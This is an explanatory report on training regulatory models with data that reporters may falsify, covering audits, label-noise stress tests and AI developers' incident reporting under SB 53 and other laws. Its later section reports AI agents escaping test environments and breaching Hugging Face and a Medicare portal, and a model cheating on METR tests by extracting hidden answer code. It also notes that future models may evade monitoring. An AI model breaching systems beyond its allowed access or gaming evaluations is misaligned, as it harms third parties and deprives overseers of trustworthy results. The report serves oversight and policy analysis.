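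Most checks on reported data look for ordinary errors. EU firms send about 53 million new or updated derivatives records a day to trade repositories, companies that collect the reports for regulators. The repositories validate the records and compare the two parties' versions of each contract. ESMA assesses its datasets for completeness, uniqueness, timeliness, validity, accuracy and consistency. None of these six criteria specifically tests for deliberate falsehood, and a deliberately false record can pass most of them if it is submitted on time and in the right format.

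Even these checks have gaps. ESMA has an accuracy check for money market funds, but its risk-based approach had not yet triggered it. ESMA also lacked a proper tool for processing reports of major IT incidents, so it had no effective first layer of validation. According to the World Economic Forum's *How better data practices are shaping the next phase of financial supervision* (2026), 38% of financial regulators call weak data governance a material barrier.

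Comparing two parties' reports is the best of these checks against lies, because a firm does not write the other party's report. The comparison can expose a firm that misreports alone, but not two firms that agree on a false figure.

More complete systems are still proposals. Gentilini sets out a pipeline that runs from the arrival of a report to a ranked list of firms, but treats reporting errors mainly as measurement error. A regulator that expects some reporters to lie would need to add protections at each stage.

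### One filing's path through the pipeline

Suppose a firm in the high-risk sector from the earlier example files its yearly report and conceals a breach.

When the report arrives, the agency should store the provenance of each field, meaning who wrote it, when and with what software. An auditor may copy the firm's injury count into a certificate, and an inspector may later copy it into a visit report. Provenance lets the agency treat the three fields as one source, even though they seem to confirm each other. The agency can also use the stored identities to keep related firms together when separate models vote.

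The agency can score the new filing immediately, but should keep it out of the training data until there has been time for corrections and appeals. IRS managers told TIGTA that audits tend to close sooner when they lead to no change in the tax owed. Suppose an agency starts 100 audits in January, and half of them will eventually find a violation. If 80% of the clean cases and 40% of the others close by December, the closed cases will be 40 clean firms and 20 violators. The violation rate among closed cases will be 33%, instead of 50%. The agency can avoid this by waiting until nearly the whole batch has closed before adding any of its cases to the training data.

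Quarantine cannot catch all misreporting. Sigma Broking's misreporting went on for more than four years before the regulator raised it, and holding every record that long would leave the model badly out of date. Filings that nobody has checked should therefore leave quarantine unlabelled rather than labelled compliant.

If a firm corrects its filing, the agency should keep both versions. The model will have to judge new filings before anyone corrects them, so the agency should train it on the features as first reported and the label as finally established. A model trained only on Sigma's corrected reports would have no examples of the faulty ones to learn from.

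For the next stage, verification, Dohotaru and colleagues recommend simple rules to catch common errors, followed by machine-learning tests for outliers. A rule would reject a negative injury count, and an outlier test might catch a count with an extra zero. The firm in this example would pass both if it chose ordinary figures. Exposing it would take outside evidence, such as worker complaints or an audit.

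Verification can also add errors if the agency deletes every record that looks odd, since some of those records may be the truthful ones. Marking suspicious records is safer than deleting them.

Audit results also guide the choice of training method. Forward correction with a single set of error rates is enough only if breaches are about equally likely to go unrecorded in every group. Otherwise the agency needs to use separate rates for each group or, where concealment is heavy, train on the audited labels alone.

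The trained model then ranks the filing for inspection, and the firm may have shaped its figures to get a low rank. Gentilini's proposed score could make this easier. For each indicator, it multiplies the severity of the problem by factors for how long it has lasted, how important the firm is, how uncertain the data are and how much the supervisor cares about that type of risk. If a firm reports no problem, severity is zero, so the product is zero too. Uncertain data raise a firm's score, so an honest firm with careless records could rank above a firm that falsifies its data carefully. A separate rule gives the largest firms closer attention whatever their scores, but a small firm could still escape notice. Random inspections would give every firm some chance of a visit.

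If an inspector finds the breach, the agency adds the corrected label to the archive, along with the reason for the visit and the firm's chance of being selected. The agency needs these last two details to correct for the inspection feedback loop. If the inspector finds nothing, the agency should record "no breach found", because the inspector may have missed something.

This last stage also depends on having enough inspectors. IRS officials told GAO that fewer audits mean less data for training models, FedScoop reported. One official said the agency might shelve a model that flags returns for audit because it may no longer have the staff to audit them.

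### How many audits are enough

The number of random audits an agency needs depends on whether it wants to detect false records or measure how common they are. If a share p of records is false, the chance that n random audits find at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 5% of records are false, 59 random audits have just over a 95% chance of finding at least one false record, and would find about three on average. If they find none, the agency can be 95% confident that no more than about 5% of records are false, but it cannot conclude that all are true.

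Measuring the rate takes many more audits. For a margin of error m at 95% confidence, the usual formula is

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m²

With p at 5%, a margin of two percentage points requires about 456 audits, and a margin of one point requires about 1,825.

Both calculations assume that auditors recognise every false record they check. If they catch only 60% of them, a true rate of 5% looks like 3%. The agency would then need 99 audits to be 95% sure of finding at least one false record, and a larger sample would make the estimate more precise but still centre it on 3%.

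The formulas also assume that the agency draws filings one at a time. To save on travel, it might instead visit ten firms and check 46 filings at each. If false filings cluster by firm, with a correlation of 0.2 between filings from the same firm, those 460 audits provide only as much information as 46 independent ones.

Rare falsehoods are much harder to find. If only 20 of the 10,000 filings are false, 59 random audits have an 11% chance of finding one, and it would take about 1,390 to reach 95%. But if all 20 are among the high-risk sector's 800 filings, about 110 random audits within the sector give the same 95% chance.

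Stratified sampling makes use of this. The agency divides the archive into groups and draws a separate random sample from each, taking more from groups where it expects problems. In the deliberate version, 62.5% of the sector's filings are false and all the others are true. The two designs compare as follows:

| | 456 audits across the archive | 228 in the sector, 228 elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Audits in the high-risk sector | about 36 | 228 |
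| Margin of error for the sector's rate | 16 points | 6 points |

To estimate the overall rate from the stratified sample, the agency has to weight each group by its size. The sector makes up 8% of the archive, so the estimate is 0.08 × 62.5% + 0.92 × 0%, or 5%. Without the weights, it would be 31%.

The 228 audits outside the suspected sector are also necessary, even though they find no false filings. The rate there could still be as high as 1.3%, or about 120 false filings, but an agency that audited only the suspected sector would know nothing about the rest. Stratifying by sector also helps little if the liar is a single small company in a sector that nobody suspects.

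The weights are correct only if the agency records how it drew the sample. An earlier GAO review found that the IRS had not finished documenting the AI models that selected cases for its National Research Program audits, according to FedScoop's *IRS dinged by GAO for subpar documentation of AI audit models*.

### Testing on verified records and unfamiliar firms

If an agency tests its model on unverified records, it may reward the model for reproducing lies. This is why the model that flags nobody scored higher than the sector rule when both were tested on the deliberate version's own labels.

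On a random sample of 456 verified filings, the sector rule would be right about 94% of the time and the model that flags nobody about 90%. We would expect the sector rule to get about 18 more filings right, with a standard deviation of six, so it would nearly always score higher even on this sample. An agency could use the same sample to compare a new model with the method it replaced. TIGTA found that the IRS had no process for this comparison.

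The agency should also split the training and test data by reporter. Suppose one parent company made all 500 concealed filings, and a random split puts 400 of them in the training set and 100 in the test set. A model trained on ownership data learns to label this company's filings compliant, then scores 100 out of 100 on its test filings if their labels are unverified. If all 500 filings go into the test set, the model has to classify them by their other features.

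Splitting by reporter can also prevent undeserved success on real violations, like that of the fraud model by Bao and colleagues.

Training and test data need to be split by time because a model in use can't learn from the future. With a random split, the model might learn from 2026 filings how firms adapted to a new rule, then be tested on filings from 2024, which could inflate its score. The training labels should also reflect only what the agency knew on the date the model would have been trained.

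Splitting the data by both firm and time leaves much of it unused. Suppose the 10,000 filings are spread evenly over five years, and every firm files equally often. The agency trains on 80% of the firms in the first three years, leaves out the fourth year so that corrections can arrive, and tests on the remaining firms in the fifth year. That leaves 4,800 filings for training and 400 for testing, with only about 40 breaches in the test set. Repeating the test with different firms held out would make the results less dependent on which firms were chosen.

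Once in use, the model will also score firms that were in its training data, so the agency should report a second result for later filings from those firms. If the model does much better on these filings than on filings from new firms, it may be relying on the firms' identities.

### A stress test with 500 false labels

Before using a model, the agency can test how false reports affect its performance by adding some to the training data. It starts with the most reliable labels it has and makes three copies, each with the same number of false labels. In the random copy, it flips labels chosen at random from the whole dataset. In the one-sided copy, it relabels randomly chosen breaches as compliant. In the concentrated copy, it does this only to breaches in one sector or company. It trains the same kind of model on each copy and tests all three models on the same verified records, then repeats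 the process with a new random selection of labels to change.

The 10,000 filings show what the results might look like. Suppose the parent company has 500 filings in the high-risk sector, all of them breaches. The sector's other 300 filings include 100 breaches, and the 9,200 filings elsewhere include 400. Each copy has 500 false labels, and in the concentrated copy they are all at the parent company. The model predicts each group's recorded breach rate, and the agency inspects the 500 filings with the highest predictions. If next year's filings follow the same true pattern, the expected results are:

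| Training labels | Predicted rate at parent company | Missed breaches: parent company | Missed breaches: rest of sector | Missed breaches: elsewhere | Compliant filings inspected | Inspection list unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All true | 100% | 0 of 500 | 100 of 100 | 400 of 400 | 0 | – |
| Random errors | 95% | 0 of 500 | 100 of 100 | 400 of 400 | 0 | 500 of 500 |
| One-sided errors | 50% | 0 of 500 | 100 of 100 | 400 of 400 | 0 | 500 of 500 |
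| Concentrated errors | 0% | 500 of 500 | 0 of 100 | about 391 of 400 | about 391 | 0 of 500 |

Random and one-sided errors do not affect the inspection list. However, one-sided errors halve every predicted rate, so an agency that inspected only filings with a predicted rate above 60% would inspect none. With concentrated errors, the list contains none of the filings that should be on it, and nearly four-fifths of the inspections go to compliant filings.

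An agency should report missed breaches separately for each group, because the total does not show which groups benefit. Here the total rises from 500 to about 891, but the model catches more breaches than before in the rest of the sector. False accusations also matter, because all 200 compliant filings in the rest of the sector now get an inspection. This happens because the firms around them reported their breaches truthfully and the parent company did not. The change in the inspection list is worth reporting even when the agency cannot verify enough filings to count missed breaches precisely.

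Varying the number of false labels shows how much concealment the model can withstand. In this example, the parent company stays at the top of the list until it conceals 334 of its 500 breaches, and falls to the bottom when it conceals 479.

The agency should run the test again with false features, since a firm that hides a breach may also change the figures that would reveal it. Even then, the test covers only the kinds of lie the agency thought of. It also measures the effect of adding falsehoods to an archive that probably contains some already, so a good result does not show that the original archive was free of them.

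### When a detector accuses an honest firm

Inspections take up compliant firms' time and money, and an accusation of falsifying records can do more harm. Most flags are wrong when manipulation is rare, so a flag should lead to an inquiry, and regulators should impose a penalty only on evidence from that inquiry.

False flags accumulate when a detector is run often. If it wrongly flags 5% of honest firms each month and its mistakes are independent from month to month, an honest firm has a 46% chance of at least one false flag in a year. If the same unusual feature triggers the detector every time, the same few honest firms get all the false flags.

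Comparing two parties' reports can also put an honest firm under suspicion. If a bank and its client report different values for the same contract, the mismatch does not show which of them is wrong. Gentilini proposes closer supervision for any firm whose rate of mismatches passes a threshold, but a firm could reach that threshold because its trading partners misreport. Before supervising a firm more closely, the agency should check whether the firm's mismatches all involve the same few partners.

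An accused firm needs to see the disputed record and the evidence that contradicts it. Gentilini argues that supervisors should be able to trace a score to individual records and reproduce it with the same version of the model, and that firms should be able to verify how it was derived. Supervisors would also have the authority to override the score. Some details of the model can still be kept secret, since a firm can defend its injury count without knowing the exact weight the model gives that count.

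If the only evidence against a firm is a high score from the model, the firm has no specific claim to rebut, so the agency should look for outside evidence, such as hospital bills or a site visit, before it accuses anyone. Someone who was not involved in the original decision should review the firm's reply, because an official who has already acted on a flag may be reluctant to withdraw it.

If the firm is right, the agency should correct every copy of the record and recalculate any score that used it. It should also look for other firms flagged for the same reason, since some may have lacked the money or expertise to object.

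An unproven flag should never become a training label. If the flag is wrong, the next model would learn to suspect similar firms, and its flags would seem to confirm the mistake. Once an inquiry has cleared a firm, its filing is a verified record that can help the detector recognise honest but unusual firms. The agency should store this record separately from the random audit sample, because a suspicion led to the check.

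Clearing a firm of one accusation should not exempt it from future checks. If it did, a dishonest firm could invite an inquiry into an accurate figure, pass, and then falsify the next one.

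## Reports and test results supplied by AI developers

New laws require the companies that build the most capable AI systems to report on their own products. These reports can go wrong in the same ways as injury logs and crash reports, because the developers write them, often about events that nobody else could have seen.

### What developers must report

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 (Broadband Breakfast, *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'*, 2026). It covers "frontier developers", companies that have trained or begun training a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with yearly revenue above $500 million must also publish the results of their catastrophic-risk assessments when they release a new model (Mondaq, *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements For Developers*). They must send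 the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of the risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months.

All frontier developers must report "critical safety incidents". National Law Review lists four kinds:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights that leads to death or injury
- loss of control over a model that leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage
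- a model deceiving its developer to get around safety controls

New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act shares some key definitions with SB 53 but has a much shorter deadline. Article 55 of the EU AI Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk" and doesn't set a deadline in days.

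| Law | Who reports incidents | To whom | Deadline | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | The EU's AI Office | "Without undue delay" | Since 2 August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers | Cal OES | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Since 1 January 2026 |
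| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | From 1 January 2027 |

An incident report can be very short. SB 53, as published by Counsel Stack, requires the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a brief description, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. IRMI quotes the same four items from the New York law.

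SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, according to the law firm ZwillGen. But few outsiders will be able to spot such statements in an incident report. CalMatters (2025) reported that the public cannot obtain the reports through records requests, and that even legislators may receive copies with trade secrets blacked out. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists 1 January 2027 as the due date for the first annual report on these incidents.

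### A major incident that nobody had to report

In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, an AI startup. California officials said the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). A training set built only from required reports could therefore omit one of the year's best-known AI incidents, even if every developer obeyed the law.

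California's attorney general has since sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was one of 80 known incidents. OpenAI replied that every major AI lab has found the same problem, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Even if the figure of 80 is right, it does not show how many reports Cal OES should have received, because most of the other incidents may also have fallen below the threshold.

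Near misses would probably be more useful for training than disasters, because there are more of them. However, LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that companies do not have to tell Cal OES about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk.

### The Medicare portal

Another OpenAI agent got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked it to research medical spending, and it was running without the usual safeguards of a public model. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened from emails and text messages tabled in parliament:

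| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since access |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June (19 June in Australia) | The agent enters the portal and retrieves public and non-public data | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the incident | 55 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency in charge of the portal | 84 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff notice the email | 85 |

OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records. The company discovered the breach while checking billions of past training and evaluation runs after the Hugging Face attack. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI said that it had wanted to finish investigating before giving agencies a detailed account, and that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

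Of the 84 days, therefore, about 55 passed before the breach was discovered and 29 between discovery and notice. A reporting deadline can shorten only the second period. A 15-day limit from discovery would have given OpenAI until about 27 August. Under the 48-hour limit that California's advisers now propose, the notice would still have come about 57 days after the breach.

The reporting period may start even later in New York. *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025) described a 72-hour limit that starts when the company determines that a critical safety incident has occurred. Berman and Oberfield were writing before the final amendments, but under such a rule a company that took a month to make that determination would have a month longer to report.

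To separate these delays, a regulator would need to know the dates when the incident happened, when the developer discovered it and when the developer reported it. SB 53 requires the report to include only the first of these. Cal OES will know when a report arrives, but unless it also asks for the discovery date, it cannot tell whether the developer met the 15-day deadline.

Anthropic's disclosure also came months after the first incident. On 30 July it announced that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The gap was 91 to 120 days, depending on the date of the first breach in April. We can't tell from these dates whether Anthropic discovered the breaches late or was slow to report them, and neither company's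 timeline is evidence that it meant to hide anything.

Voluntary reports can leave out particular kinds of incident. On 16 September, OpenAI published six reports of model misbehaviour that did not appear to include the Medicare breach. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* explains that OpenAI puts cases affecting a third party on a "Slow Track", while the six came from faster tracks. A dataset built from those six reports would presumably have contained no incidents affecting third parties, the kind a regulator most needs to know about.

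A company also has to look for incidents before it can report them. If two developers have the same number of breaches but only one searches its old logs, a model trained on reports will learn to rate the more careful developer as more dangerous.

### One set of test runs, three results

The rule for labelling test results can change them just as much. In June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time.

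The model often cheated. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test or uses a method that the task forbids. In one task, for instance, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
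| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

For example, suppose a model attempts a task 20 times. It succeeds honestly in eight runs, fails honestly in six and cheats in six. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% if those runs are discarded and 70% if cheating counts as success. The task is beyond the model's 50% time horizon under the first rule and within it under the other two.

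Discarding the disputed runs left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks, so it was not a neutral compromise. Only five of the suite's 228 tasks were designed to take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*.

METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. It judged from other evidence that the model was not far beyond existing ones. It also notes that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats.

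A search for manipulated data would not flag any of these estimates, because none is a false record. But if one developer published a figure of 11 hours and another published 71, a regulator might conclude that the second model was far more capable when the developers had only used different labelling rules. Developers could prevent this by reporting the number of honest successes, honest failures and cheating runs for each task, so that the regulator could apply the same rule to every model.

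### Too few reports to correct the errors

Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page describes a portal for confidential reports and does not mention any model trained on them. An agency that wanted to train such a model would have very little data, because SB 53 is less than a year old and New York's duties have not yet taken effect.

Few companies train models of this size, which makes it hard to estimate how reliable each reporter is. Suppose an audit finds five real incidents at one developer, one of which the developer had not reported. The estimated error rate is 20%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 72%. Pooling data from several developers would narrow the interval, but only by assuming that they make errors at similar rates.

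Voting among separately trained models has the same difficulty. If each developer's reports go to a different model, each model learns from one company's few incidents and would probably predict very little.

The most serious incidents are the rarest. Suppose they happen across the industry once every five years on average, independently of one another. The chance of a year with no reports would be 82% if developers reported every incident and 90% if they hid half of them. A year without reports would therefore be almost no evidence that developers are honest.

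Comparing two sources also works poorly with such small numbers. If a developer reports six incidents, outsiders find four, and two appear on both lists, the earlier formula gives an estimated total of 12. The estimate would be 24 if one incident appeared on both lists, and eight if three did. The regulator might also struggle to tell whether two brief descriptions refer to the same incident.

The definitions will probably change before much data has accumulated. *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (CalMatters, 2026) reports that in September 2026 California's governor ordered agencies to recommend how to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents". *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026) reports that OpenAI had called for amendments to SB 53 the month before. On its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, the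 California Department of Technology also invites comments on the terms "frontier model" and "frontier developer", which determine who has to report.

If the state lowers the threshold in 2027, the number of reports could rise sharply even if AI systems become no more dangerous. An agency could avoid this break in the data by relabelling old incidents under the new definition, but the brief description required by law may not contain enough detail. The agency would also have no reports of incidents that fell below the old threshold.

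### What outsiders could verify

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the approach behind SB 53 as trusting developers to manage and disclose their risks while giving government the power to check their claims. Test results are the easier part to check, because an auditor with access to the model can rerun the tests. METR also had access to GPT-5.6 Sol's raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, which can help show whether the model cheated.

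It is much harder to check whether a list of incidents is complete. METR saw the incidents that OpenAI chose to share, and it cautions that future models that misbehave less visibly may have learned to evade monitoring. It argues that an ordinary pre-release evaluation cannot rule this out, because that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

An embedded evaluator, who works inside the company, could have access to the logs. The evaluator could then establish when an incident happened and when staff first noticed it, and look for similar unreported incidents. In September 2026, Anthropic committed to embedded third-party evaluators, according to AI Central's *Safety or Smoke and Mirrors?*.

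The evaluator would be unlikely to find rare breaches by reading runs at random. If 100 runs in a billion involved a breach, a random sample of 10,000 would have a 0.1% chance of including one. But if network logs showed that only 100,000 runs connected to outside systems, and all 100 breaches were among them, a random sample of 3,000 of those runs would have a 95% chance of including at least one. This relies on the logs being complete, so the evaluator should also test whether an agent can reach the internet without being logged.

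Outside organisations can also supply independent records. Hugging Face detected the intrusion into its own systems, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). The research group Transluce found three further episodes from May and June in which agents had probed websites for weaknesses. Diario TI's *Un agente de OpenAI accedió sin autorización a un portal de Medicare* reports that none was a confirmed breach and that Transluce directly linked only two to agents attributed to OpenAI. A regulator should therefore record them as possible incidents rather than as breaches that OpenAI failed to report.

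Outside evaluators still depend on the developer's cooperation. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its report. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on non-public information. METR therefore warns readers not to treat its evaluation as formal oversight. A METR staff member told a California Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

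California's advisers have proposed licensing auditors and considering whether the state, rather than the developer, should assign them, much as the researchers assigned them in Gujarat. They also want independent testing throughout a model's training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). These were still recommendations in November 2026. Illinois had already passed the first US law to require third-party safety auditors, KTVU reported.
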